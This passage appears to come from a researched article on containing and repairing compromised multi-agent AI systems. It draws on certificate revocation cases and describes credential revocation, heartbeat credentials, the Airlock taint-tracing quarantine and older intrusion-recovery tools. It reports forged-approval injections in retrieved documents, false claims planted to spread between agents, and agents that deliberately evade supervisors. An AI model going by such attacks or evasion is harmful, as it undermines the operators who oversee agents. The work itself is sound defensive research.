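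Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why the maker of Firefox stopped trusting the certificate authority DigiNotar entirely. DigiNotar had known of fraudulent certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody could say how many existed, and attackers were using them. Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had detected and contained a breach and reported it immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only the fraudulent certificates. The same attacker may have carried out both breaches, since Fox-IT found a phrase in a script at DigiNotar that had also appeared after the Comodo breach. Mozilla's narrower quarantine of Comodo depended partly on its confidence in the company, as well as on knowing the extent of the damage.

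Revoking trust in DigiNotar disrupted Dutch public services, which used its certificates for functions such as citizen login, vehicle registration and property registration. Mozilla at first exempted DigiNotar's government certificates because the Dutch government's computer emergency team considered them safe. The government withdrew that assessment within days, after an audit, and Mozilla ended the exemption. Computerwoche reported that the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, told citizens not to log in to government websites until the sites had new certificates from other suppliers.

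Browser makers could reject certificates faster than the services could replace them. The government certificates were formally revoked only on September 28, eight days after a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt. Most of its other public certificates were revoked on November 1, but the tax administration kept using its own, with extra security measures.

Even the family-wide measure of removing DigiNotar's root missed some descendants at first, because another authority had also signed some of DigiNotar's intermediate certificates and they could still be trusted through that authority. Mozilla fixed this by explicitly distrusting the root and several intermediates, according to its second DigiNotar security advisory (2011). A family-wide shutdown misses any descendant that isn't on the list of the family, as with the checkpoint that OpenAI found late when it shut down a model family in July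 2026.

### Let's Encrypt's three million certificates

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority whose certificates last 90 days, had a much better list when it discovered an error in 2020. A domain's owner can publish a CAA record to limit which authorities may issue certificates for the domain. An authority must check this record no more than eight hours before issuing a certificate.

Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) reports that if a request covered ten domains that needed a fresh check, the software checked one of them ten times and skipped the other nine. Someone could therefore obtain a certificate for a domain whose owner had since forbidden Let's Encrypt to issue one. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates two minutes after it confirmed the bug and deployed a fix about two hours later.

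In its notice to subscribers (2020), Let's Encrypt reported 3,048,289 affected certificates, about 2.6% of those active. It could look up the current CAA record for each certificate's domain. When it found the bug, only 445 of the certificates, or about one in 6,850, belonged to domains that forbade it to issue certificates, and it gave these the highest priority for revocation. Such a record indicated risk but didn't prove that the certificate had been issued in error, because the domain's owner could have added the record afterward.

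Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke all three million certificates by March 5. Let's Encrypt asked for an exemption, and Mozilla replied that it does not grant them and that each certificate authority must weigh the harm of revoking against the harm of waiting. *Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug* (2020), Let's Encrypt's incident record on Mozilla's bug tracker, gives the final figures.

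| Certificates | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked by the deadline | 1,711,396 | 56% |
| Left valid at the deadline | 1,336,893 | 44% |
| Total affected | 3,048,289 | 100% |

Just before the deadline, Let's Encrypt had announced a slightly lower revocation total, made up of 1,706,505 certificates it knew subscribers had replaced and the 445 priority cases.

About 65% of the certificates left valid were still in use, and revoking them would have caused errors on working websites. Let's Encrypt also feared that users who saw the errors might look up how to turn off revocation checks and never turn them back on, or learn to ignore security warnings. Mass false quarantine could therefore have made later, justified revocations less effective.

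Let's Encrypt kept scanning twice a week and revoking certificates that subscribers had replaced. By May 4, 124,940 remained, compared with the 532,821 it would have expected from expiration alone, and by May 29 none were left.

### How records set the width of a quarantine

If nothing in the records separates good descendants from bad, each has the same estimated chance of being bad, so the threshold rule gives the same answer for the whole family. The databases on DigiNotar's eight servers held about 124,000 certificates, including expired ones. With 531 known to be fraudulent, a certificate picked at random had about a 1 in 230 chance of being one of them. Revoking the whole family made sense if missing a fraudulent certificate was more than about 230 times as bad as revoking a genuine one. It was probably far worse than that, because a single certificate had exposed traffic from 300,000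 addresses.

With good records, an operator can divide the family into groups with different risks and decide separately about each. Let's Encrypt had one group of 445 certificates and another of three million. Its case makes records look more valuable than they are, however, because the problem was a software bug, with no intruder to corrupt the logs, and a missed certificate was unlikely to do harm. Comodo's case is a fairer one to compare with DigiNotar's.

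The DigiNotar investigation also suggests that a lineage record should identify each agent by the identifier the stop command uses. A log of role names alone would leave an operator in the same position as Fox-IT with its 198 log entries. A separate record of when each agent held working credentials could clear some agents that an attacker reached but could not have used, as the card in the vault did for the payment certificates. Deleting a revoked agent could destroy this evidence, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives agents separate "suspended" and "retired" states that keep their audit records.

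### Work that outlives a revoked parent

An agent's credentials are usually tokens that give it access to services such as email or a code repository. Before an operator revokes a compromised agent's token, the agent may have queued jobs, passed credentials to subagents or started tasks on another company's servers. Some of this work runs without another check of the agent's token, so revoking the token may not stop it.

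*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, but the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can use it to complete the reservation.

Zhu and Wang propose a stricter standard called root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant of authority, such as a user's permission to book travel. The root is quiescent when there is proof that it can no longer lead to any new protected action, meaning an action that needs authorization. The proof takes four steps:

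1. The operator makes a "cut", a permanent record that the grant has ended. Nobody can issue new authority under it from then on.
2. Every service that can carry out a protected action installs a "fence", which rejects requests that rely on the old grant.
3. Each service accounts for actions it accepted before its fence was in place and for any jobs, timers or credentials that remain.
4. A verifier matches messages that services sent with messages that others received or rejected.

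The last step is necessary because two services can both correctly report empty queues while a message is traveling between them.

The verdict is "quiescent" if the proof is complete, "not quiescent" if the verifier finds live work, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A timeout never counts as success. By this standard, DigiNotar's status in late July 2011 was indeterminate, although its staff believed they had contained the breach.

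In Zhu and Wang's tests, an already scheduled action went ahead in both runs that only canceled the task and in the one run that made a cut without a fence. With both a cut and a fence, the service rejected the action in both runs. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a process with outdated information tried it. All 17 test cases ended as expected.

The tests used a local simulation, so they do not show that commercial services could supply the necessary evidence. If a service offers no fence, no expiry and no reliable way to check its state, the verdict must remain indeterminate. Quiescence also does not undo earlier actions.

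### Agents with more than one source of authority

Revoking one grant doesn't have to stop every agent that relied on it. Suppose grants A and B each authorize a shared worker. As in the algebra for database queries, B still authorizes the worker after A is revoked, unless the worker's job needs both. Zhu and Wang let the worker continue only if its remaining job passes a new authorization check that does not depend on A.

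Stopping a whole family tree ignores this distinction. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a formula for the agents that should lose authority when an operator withdraws a single delegation, e, from a network of delegations, G:

affected agents = reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a root by valid delegations, and the backslash means "except those in". An agent loses authority only if every chain of delegations leading to it includes e.

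The researchers compared this formula with two simpler rules on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent.

| Rule | Exactly right | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | Stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid parent |
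| Stop only descendants in the same organization | 49.0% | Missed descendants in all 880 cases that crossed into another organization |
| Apply the formula | 100% | None |

The percentages cover 1,960 withdrawals, but only about 98 of these were distinct because each workflow ran 20 times. The workflows were also controlled examples, and error rates in real deployments could be quite different.

An operator who withdraws several delegations at once needs to calculate their combined effect. If the operator withdraws only A's or only B's delegation to the shared worker, the other remains. A program that considers each withdrawal separately would therefore stop no agents, even though withdrawing both leaves the worker with no authority. In randomly generated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

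The formula identifies which agents still have permission to act, but those agents could still be compromised. An operator would still need to trace what the shared worker read from A, or test the worker, before letting it continue.

### Credentials that lapse unless renewed

Let's Encrypt could leave over a million certificates in place partly because all of them would expire within 90 days. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the same idea to agents on a scale of seconds. A parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat. Its children must attach a recent heartbeat whenever they use their credentials, and services reject any that are too old. If the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and its descendants lose access, even if no revocation order reaches them.

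The longest a child should keep access after its parent stops is

W = maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error.

With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a clock error of one second, W is 41 seconds. An ordinary one-hour access token could remain usable for up to 3,600 seconds.

Deochake tested heartbeats on five worker agents whose parent had been shut down. With ordinary tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, shutting down the root cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. Forty-eight calls could still do considerable damage, so an operator may need to block the most dangerous actions immediately.

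A shorter maximum age stops compromised agents sooner but also cuts off more clean ones. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services refused 1.11% of legitimate requests with a maximum age of 10 seconds and 0.15% with a maximum age of 30 seconds. A wrongful refusal does limited harm because access returns with the next valid heartbeat.

Stopping the parent's heartbeats cuts off its whole family, including clean agents. The parent can instead withhold heartbeats from one child, but that is little help if the parent is compromised. If each agent has a separate identity, a service can revoke one agent's access without affecting its siblings. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested this with fake credentials planted as bait. In one trial, the service revoked three attacking agents' access as soon as they used the bait, and other agents kept theirs. In another, a legitimate agent that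 already had the correct key used the bait anyway and lost its access.

Restoring an agent from an earlier copy could bring back authority that the operator has since revoked. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) combines revocation by ancestry with protection against such rollbacks.

Heartbeats fail if an attacker steals the parent's signing key, because the attacker can keep producing valid ones. Deochake recommends storing the key in secure hardware. If someone steals it anyway, the operator has to tell every service to reject it, much as browser makers had to reject DigiNotar's root certificate.

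## Airlock: stopping only the agents and actions that bad data reached

Revoking a compromised agent's credentials does not stop an unrelated agent that has read its output and holds valid credentials of its own. Airlock, which Zhan and colleagues described in November 2026, finds such agents by tracing which agents read what. It then blocks them while the rest of the system keeps working.

The tracing has to cover actions that agents have not yet issued, because most of the preventable harm has not started when the alert arrives. In seven test workflows, a late alert typically came when the bad output had reached five tasks, about half the number it would eventually reach. By then, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable, so canceling only queued actions would have prevented almost none of them.

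### From an alert to a list of tainted agents

Each machine runs a supervising program that handles every registered message, file access and outside action. Agents have no passwords for devices or the messaging system, so they have to go through this program. It checks each request against the agent's permissions and logs the request.

Permissions narrow at each step down the family tree:

child's permissions ⊆ administrator's grant to the child ∩ parent's permissions.

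A child agent can do only what the administrator and its parent's permissions both allow. For example, if the parent can only control the lamps on one floor, and the administrator lets the child control the lamps in Room 2 on that floor and send email, the child can control those lamps but can't send email.

Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but they do not keep bad data out. An agent that reads a corrupted calendar can light the wrong room without exceeding its permissions. A central coordinator therefore combines the logs from all the machines into a provenance graph and uses it to trace taint through data and shared memory.

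When an alert names a faulty output, the coordinator marks that output as tainted and traces forward. A task v becomes tainted if it used something tainted, u, no earlier than u became tainted:

t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v).

Suppose one agent reads a shared schedule at 9:00, a faulty planner adds a wrong entry at 9:05, and a second agent reads the schedule at 9:10. Only the second agent is tainted. If the first agent reads the schedule again at 9:15, its work from then on is tainted too, but its earlier work stays clean.

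### Full quarantine and the minimum cut

Airlock can respond in two ways. Full quarantine, the default, pauses every tainted agent, withdraws its permission to act on the outside world, and holds everything tainted that it has produced or scheduled. This response needs no calculation beyond the trace.

The other response, the minimum cut, can leave tainted agents running but blocks every path from them to a protected action. The operator decides beforehand which actions to protect, such as commands to devices. Each message, task or action that could come next is given an estimate of the healthy work that blocking it would interrupt, and the minimum cut is the set with the lowest total that closes every path. The name comes from a classic mathematical problem of finding the pipes with the smallest total capacity to close so that no water can flow from a source to a drain.

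In an example with invented costs, an assistant has read a corrupted schedule. It answers users' questions and can switch on a lamp. Of these two actions, only switching on the lamp is protected. The assistant has also sent a note to a reporting agent, but the note has not been delivered yet. Once it arrives, the reporting agent will send an email, which is also a protected action.

| Possible block | Cost | Path to the lamp | Path to the email |
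|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the assistant | 5 | Closed | Closed |
| Revoke the assistant's lamp permission | 1 | Closed | Open |
| Hold the note | 1 | Open | Closed |
| Revoke the reporting agent's email permission | 3 | Open | Closed |

The minimum cut is to revoke the lamp permission and hold the note, with a total weight of 2. The assistant keeps answering questions. Pausing the assistant would also close both paths, but with a weight of 5.

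A tainted agent that is actually harmless loses only its access to protected actions. Because the loss is limited, the earlier threshold rule justifies acting on weaker suspicion.

Finding the minimum cut can be hard when one block closes several routes, as when an operator revokes a credential that several agents share. Zhan and colleagues prove that this general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes easy when each block applies to a single agent or target and broader blocks fully contain narrower ones. Airlock checks for this condition. If it holds, Airlock uses a fast method, which took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests. Otherwise, it uses a slower exact method.

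### Holding first and releasing later

A block helps only if it arrives before the action it is meant to stop. When Airlock plans a cut, it counts a block only if

current time + planning allowance + control delay < earliest time of the action.

The default allowance is 50 milliseconds and the default delay is 400, so Airlock assumes a new block can't stop anything due within 450 milliseconds. If the note in the example will arrive in 200 milliseconds, neither holding it nor pausing the assistant will stop it in time. The lowest-cost cut is then to revoke both the lamp and email permissions, for a total of 4. The reporting agent will read the note and become tainted, but it won't be able to send the email.

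The control delay is only an estimate. On the busiest machine, the slowest 1% of commands took about 2.3 seconds or more. Airlock therefore holds more than it expects to need and releases the excess later:

1. **Hold.** It applies the cut and also holds new output from every agent that the taint could still reach. If a deadline is too close, it freezes everything leaving the tainted agents.
2. **Confirm.** Each machine confirms that its blocks are in force. The coordinator reads the machine's log up to that point, updates the taint and checks that no path to a protected action remains.
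3. **Release.** The coordinator recalculates the cheapest cut and lifts the holds it no longer needs, as long as every path stays closed. Revocations are permanent.

Multiphase database confinement follows the same order. If a confirmation is missing, Airlock releases nothing and reports the result as "indeterminate", the verdict that Zhu and Wang use for incomplete evidence.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action can reach a protected target after the confirmation step. The proof assumes that the alert identified the true source and that every action passes through the supervising programs. Actions can still get through between the alert and the confirmation, which took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests.

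### Comparison with other controls

The main comparison used LangGraph and Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents. Simple programs with fixed instructions stood in for the agents, so every control faced the same faults. A run was clean if no action based on bad data reached a protected target after the alert. Kept work is the share of healthy work at risk that finished without being redone.

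| Control | Clean runs | Median work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Canceling only the faulty agent did not work because other agents had already read its output. The cancellation command in Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for A2A, applies to one named task. Zhan and colleagues reviewed seven agent frameworks and protocols and found no built-in control that acts on the agents downstream of a bad output.

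Even the agent an operator orders to stop may not stop at once. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks and found that pausing, canceling or timing out a run did not reliably stop its effects in any of them.

Returning to a checkpoint in LangGraph removes the fault but repeats work. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, every step after the checkpoint runs again, including model calls and requests to outside services, and the results may differ. In the Airlock comparison, this reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions.

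A further comparison ran several containment strategies on Airlock's own software, 54 times each. One strategy, from *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a trained neural network to examine the messages between agents after each round of discussion and flag suspects, then cuts the suspects' outgoing links. In one of the paper's own tests, with GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain, attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time after three rounds, compared with 45.9% without the defense.

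In the Airlock comparison, cutting the flagged agent's future links left only 12 of 54 runs clean, again because others had already read its output. The comparison tested G-Safeguard's response but not its detector, since every strategy received the same alert naming the original source. G-Safeguard's detector might have flagged the readers in later rounds.

Stopping every task that the workflow's plan placed downstream of the fault left all 54 runs clean but kept a median of only 38% of the work. Full quarantine, which traces what agents actually read, also left all 54 clean and kept 83%.

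### How much the minimum cut adds

The medians of 83% and 100% exaggerate the difference between Airlock's two responses. Across 48 matched runs, the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine. The data were compatible with anything from 1.8 points less to 10.6 points more. The cut did better in five of the 16 combinations of workflow and alert time and worse in two, with no clear difference in the other nine.

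The cut had a large advantage only in tests where the fault spread densely, with every tainted agent also taking undeclared actions and starting new tasks. In those tests, the cut kept 100% of the work and full quarantine kept 54%, but the result comes from ten runs of a single workflow. In 1,860 simulated runs with spreading faults, the cut kept about 0.8 percentage points less work than full quarantine and was clean about 0.9 points more often.

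Most of Airlock's benefit seems to come from the tracing. A simpler version, which held tainted outputs and actions without pausing any agents, was clean in all 54 runs and kept a median of 94% of the work. It used 7 control messages per run, compared with 26.5 for the cut. Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the cut would contain more runs than this version when faults spread, but both contained every run. They did not try the simpler version under dense spread.

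The quality of the cut also depends on how well Airlock estimates the work that will be lost. Across 172 runs, the estimates had a correlation of just 0.13 with the work actually lost, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One reason is that they count almost no loss for revoking an idle agent's permission, even if the agent has work planned. Basing the estimates for revocations on expected future work raised the correlation to 0.7 in a later calculation, but the researchers have not reported a live test of the new estimates.

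### A building with a corrupted calendar

Airlock's most realistic test used language models and physical lamps. Agents on three computers used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby, and an assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. Zhan and colleagues corrupted one booking as it was read, either by the planner at the root or by one room's agent. They ran 161 tests on six model setups, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 and the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B.

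The model that read the corrupted booking accepted it in every run with a fault. After the alert, the agents took a total of 135 wrong protected actions without containment and none with either of Airlock's responses.

When the fault was at the root, the assistant answered none of its six questions under full quarantine. Under the minimum cut it answered five correctly, and the fault affected only the question about the corrupted room. When the fault was in one room's agent, the other rooms carried out all 20 of their scheduled lamp commands.

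The cut did less well in a simpler smart-home test, where a long-running assistant had stored a bad schedule in its shared memory before the alert. The cut blocked all the lamp commands that would have followed, but the assistant still gave an average of 32.6 tainted answers per run and no correct ones. The cut did not block the tainted answers because the researchers had not listed answers as protected actions. Full quarantine did prevent them. An operator whose users rely on an assistant's answers would need to protect those too. Neither the cut nor full quarantine repairs the memory, which requires a separate rollback.

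When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, a much narrower response was enough. Blocking the schedule at its source kept all 45 answers correct and stopped every wrong lamp command. Both of Airlock's responses averaged nine correct answers, because their hold on the schedule arrived in time in only one of five runs.

### Limits of the tracing

In all of these comparisons, Airlock received an alert that named the true source of the fault. An operator may see only a symptom, such as a wrong lamp coming on. Zhan and colleagues tested this case in 36 runs, where the coordinator traced back from the symptom and ranked possible sources. It always ranked the task showing the symptom first and the true source second. Containment that started from the top-ranked task was clean in 27 runs. The nine failures were all in one workflow, where the true source had also fed other branches.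 Starting from every plausible source would have covered those branches, but it could also have stopped more healthy work.

Airlock also treats every input a task received as used, unless the task declares otherwise. This makes false quarantine more likely, because a task can receive an input without depending on it. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, one agent read an outdated version three times, and Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared message board as tainted. An agent that read a tainted document to fix it did not clear the incident.

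How much this matters depends on where the fault starts. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim only if its output states the claim or relies on it. They planted a false claim in the first agent of workflows built on six frameworks, and in five of them every agent eventually adopted it. Marking every reader as tainted would have been about right in those five.

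In a LangGraph workflow with one supervisor and several workers, however, the infection rate was 100% when the claim started with the supervisor and 9.7% when it started with a worker, because the supervisor acted as a barrier. Airlock's rule would taint the supervisor as soon as it received the worker's message, and then every worker it instructed afterward, so most of these quarantines would be false.

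The most serious practical limit is scale. Zhan and colleagues ran a workflow of 63 agents 22 times, dividing it among 16, 32 or, in six runs, 63 logical sites, each with its own supervising program. Only one run was clean, and it used 16 sites. No run reached the confirmation step. The coordinator still made most decisions in under a second, but the logs it needed arrived too late, with typical delays of 52 to 91 seconds at 63 sites. The coordinator correctly reported that it could not confirm containment, and it did not release any holds too early.

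The researchers report that a single coordinator becomes overloaded beyond roughly ten agents on three machines. The July 2026 incident involved about 1,200 agents. The overload also weakens the evidence from simulation, which assumed that logs arrive instantly. The simulation predicted that every run at 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten runs in the real test was clean.

Logging is practical on a smaller scale. It added 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to each handover between agents, but the workflows' total running times stayed within 8.5% of A2A's because the agents' own work took up most of that time.

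Airlock can trace only what passes through its supervising programs, so it would miss unregistered routes such as shared container networks. Zhan and colleagues also exclude agents that deliberately evade those programs.

### Blocking good work during an attack

Checks on what agents do can also stop legitimate work. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. Their system had a supervisor, a researcher that retrieved documents, a validator that approved or refused tasks and an executor that carried them out. In one attack, a retrieved document contained a forged claim that another agent had already approved the task.

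With forged approvals in its input, the validator blocked every unsafe task but also 49.1% of the legitimate ones. The researchers then added an observer, a separate call to the same model that removed the forged approvals before the text reached the validator. This reduced wrongful blocking to 7.4%, or 8 of 108 legitimate trials.

These rates apply to legitimate tasks during an attack and are a poor guide to false alarms in normal operation. The observer removed nothing when the documents were clean. The 49.1% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 70%, because it comes from three repetitions of 60 tasks with one model. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so a subtler attacker might get past the observer more often than the 2.8% seen here.

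With the observer in place, the validator wrongly approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, compared with none before. No harm followed, because the executor checked every action against a separate policy. The executor's checks also stopped every unsafe action when the researchers replaced the validator with a compromised program that approved everything. Without the checks, all of those actions went ahead. When the attacker also had the key for signing approvals, signatures alone offered no protection, but the policy check still stopped every unsafe action.

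An independent check like this can make it safer to leave a compromised agent running for a while, but only if the check's policy is right. In this study, the policy agreed with the correct answer on all 60 tasks. A policy based only on permissions would miss the corrupted calendar, because turning on a meeting room's lamp is permitted even when the booking is wrong.

### Tracing influence through paraphrase

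A provenance graph could support a narrower quarantine if it showed which readers the bad data had actually influenced. NeuroTaint, the tracing tool in *Ghost in the Agent*, tries to establish this from the logs after a run. It uses three kinds of evidence:

- **Content.** It looks for copied words, then for passages with a similar meaning, in case an agent has paraphrased or summarized the source.
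- **Decisions.** If the text shows no trace, it replaces the source with neutral content and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.
- **Memory.** It stores the taint along with anything an agent saves, so that it can link an action to a document the agent read days earlier.

NeuroTaint's test used 400 scenarios, half of which involved real influence. NeuroTaint had 16 false alarms and 13 misses, while FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on whether a path exists from a source to an action, had 106 false alarms and 92 misses. Airlock's default rule is more like FIDES's, but it also follows shared memory, so FIDES's error rates are only a rough guide to Airlock's.

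Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved influence that had weakened through repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory. In the other three, the source had changed what the agent did but left little trace in the text of the action. Most false alarms came from outputs that covered the same topic as the source or that the model could have produced from its general knowledge.

The test for influence on decisions is also weaker than rerunning the agent. It relies on another model's prediction of what the agent would have done, and the confidence score is that model's own estimate.

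An operator could use Airlock to hold every tainted agent and then use NeuroTaint to decide which to examine first. NeuroTaint's audit averaged a quarter of a second per unit of execution, so it could finish while the agents were paused. Of the 197 scenarios that NeuroTaint cleared, 13 (6.6%) involved real influence. That is below the one-in-ten threshold from the earlier example, but NeuroTaint checks only the actions an agent has already taken, not what it might still do with malicious text in its memory.

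## Repairing operating systems and agent memory after an intrusion

Containing a compromise leaves its effects in place. Paused agents may still hold malicious text, and the files, memories and answers they produced may still be wrong. In the 2000s, researchers studying break-ins to ordinary computers faced the same problem. As with databases, restoring a backup discards legitimate work along with the damage. A more selective repair has to find where the intruder got in, trace what was affected and undo only that.

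### Tracing back to the entry point

BackTracker, a 2003 tool for Linux, traces an intrusion back from a symptom such as an altered file. While the computer runs, BackTracker logs operations by which one program or file can affect another, such as starting a program or writing to a file. After an intrusion, it reads the log backward and keeps only events that happened early enough that they could have affected the symptom. If a program wrote the altered file at 3:00, BackTracker keeps a document the program read at 2:00 but drops one it read at 4:00.

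BackTracker's developers tested it on a deliberately vulnerable computer that attracted real attackers. In one attack, the day's log contained about 1.2 million events and 155,344 objects (programs, files and file names). Tracing back from an altered login program reduced these to 5,281 objects, and filtering out common sources of noise left 24. These led to the web server through which the attacker had got in. BackTracker also found the entry point in two other real attacks and in one the developers staged.

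The filters were necessary because some files connect almost everything. Every login reads and writes the list of current users, for example, so without a filter each session appears to depend on all earlier ones. But a filter can hide a real step in an attack. BackTracker also misses the link when an attacker steals a password and later logs in with it, because nothing on the computer connects the two events.

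BackTracker traces an intrusion back to its entry point but does not repair the damage. Repair also requires tracing forward from the entry point, which makes much more activity suspect. For example, every login reads the password file, so if an intruder edits it, everything users do after their next login becomes suspect.

### Undoing tainted changes

*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes Taser, which traces back from a symptom to possible sources, from which an administrator picks the real one. Taser then traces forward and marks everything that source affected as tainted. To repair each tainted file, it takes an old copy from a snapshot and replays only the legitimate changes.

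Goel and colleagues tested three rules for how taint spreads. Under the cautious rule, almost any kind of read from a tainted file taints the program that reads it. The middle rule ignores reads of a file's name and attributes, such as its permissions. The permissive rule also ignores reads of a file's contents, so taint spreads mainly when a tainted program starts another program or writes a file, or when somebody runs a tainted file.

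The researchers staged six incidents, including a break-in to store illegal pictures, a tampered database and a software installation in the wrong place. Repairing all six correctly took about 1,800 recovery actions. The table gives the total errors across the six incidents.

| Method | Wrongly undone, repair after a day | Missed, after a day | Wrongly undone, after a week | Missed, after a week |
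|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | 7,338 | 0 | 26,654 | 0 |
| Taser, cautious rule | 16 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Taser, middle rule | 11 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Taser, permissive rule | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

These totals overstate Taser's precision. In two incidents, the cautious and middle rules at first tainted so much legitimate activity that the researchers set Taser to ignore certain shared files, including the password file. That exemption caused the middle rule's two misses, because the attacker had added an account to the password file and used that account two days later to store more pictures.

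In the database incident, the attacker planted a login key, came back six hours later and deleted records. Under the permissive rule, Taser missed the second visit because it ignored the login's read of the planted key. Under the other two rules, it caught the visit and restored the database to its state just before it. But legitimate users had updated the database afterward, and Taser could only flag those updates as conflicts, not recover them, a loss the table does not count.

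No single rule was best in every incident, so Goel and colleagues ran all three and compared the results. Actions that all three rules recommended were probably correct, and the rest were few enough for a person to check. An agent operator could likewise isolate the agents that every quarantine rule selects and inspect those that only the cautious rule selects.

Delay made repair slower but not much less accurate. Under the cautious rule, tracing and repair took about five minutes on average when done one day after the attack, and about an hour when done a week after.

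### Rerunning only what the attack changed

Taser can keep or undo a piece of work, but it cannot redo legitimate work that went wrong because of the attack. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system built to do this. After an administrator identifies the intruder's first action, Retro removes it, restores the files it changed and reruns later actions that used those files. If a rerun changes other files, Retro repeats the process for the actions that used them.

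Retro avoids rerunning the whole computer by stopping wherever the repair doesn't change the result. Suppose an intruder adds an account to the password file, and Alice later logs in. Her login read the altered file, so Taser's cautious rule would taint it. Retro reruns only the small function that looks up Alice's entry. If the function returns the same entry as before, Retro leaves the rest of her session unchanged.

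This comparison had a large effect in some attacks and none in others. After an attacker changed an administrator's password, Retro repaired 7 objects with the comparison and 724 without it. After an attacker replaced the program that handles remote logins, Retro repaired 880 objects with or without it. Every later session had passed through the malicious program, and Retro could not rerun the users' own computers, so it prompted the administrator to redo each session by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system.

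Retro repaired all ten attacks in the tests, including Taser's six, without wrongly undoing or missing anything. Five of the repairs needed no human input according to the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives six. In the others, a person had to either redo some work or confirm that Retro could ignore a conflicting session.

Retro's logging slows the system and takes up a lot of storage, even when there is no intrusion. On a single processor core, it slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Under the heaviest workloads, running time rose by up to 127% and the logs reached 150 GB a day. Retro deletes old logs when it needs space, so it cannot repair an intrusion that began before the oldest remaining log.

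Retro's shortcut would rarely work inside an agent's conversation, because removing a poisoned document changes the input to every later step. It is more useful between agents. If a parent agent is rerun without the document and gives its child the same task, the operator can keep the child's work. The wording of the task may vary between runs, so the operator would need to judge whether the two messages mean the same thing.

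### Dependency explosion

If a long-running program reads one bad file, a simple tracing rule marks everything the program writes afterward as tainted, even if most of that output has nothing to do with the file. Security researchers call this dependency explosion, and it can make almost everything suspect.

One remedy is to split a program's activity into smaller units and trace each separately. Taser does this for web servers, which handle requests from many unrelated visitors, by starting a new unit whenever a server process reads from a different visitor's connection. In one of the six incidents, an intruder uploaded pictures to a photo-sharing site, and the correct repair took 39 actions.

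| Tracing rule | Wrongly undone with one unit per connection | Wrongly undone with one unit per process |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 11 | 415 |
| Middle | 11 | 415 |
| Permissive | 0 | 125 |

Without splitting, the cautious rule's errors rose to 701 when repair started a week later. The number would have been even higher if the server had not regularly replaced its processes.

Splitting alone was not enough, because every visit to the site read a shared index of albums, which reconnected the units. Goel and colleagues also had to exempt the index from tracing. Splitting also assumes that a process carries nothing harmful from one visitor to the next. If it does, tracing can miss part of the attack.

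An agent that does all its work in one long conversation resembles the unsplit server. Nobody can safely split the conversation into separate tasks afterward, because once a poisoned page enters it, the model normally receives that page again with every later task.

An operator can split the work in advance by starting a fresh conversation for each task or small group of tasks. Suppose an agent does 200 tasks, and one of them, equally likely to be any, involves a poisoned page. That task and all later ones in the same conversation are suspect. For a conversation of n tasks, the average number of suspect tasks is

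(n + 1)/2.

One conversation of 200 tasks leaves about 100 tasks suspect, ten conversations of 20 leave about 10, and 200 separate conversations leave one. These figures hold only if the conversations share no memory. If they all read and write the same notes file, that file has the same effect as the album index.

### Rolling back an agent's memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) adapts selective repair to agents that keep memories between sessions. The method starts after an agent has given a wrong answer and somebody has identified the faulty memories. It tries to correct the answer and clean the memory while keeping whatever is still valid.

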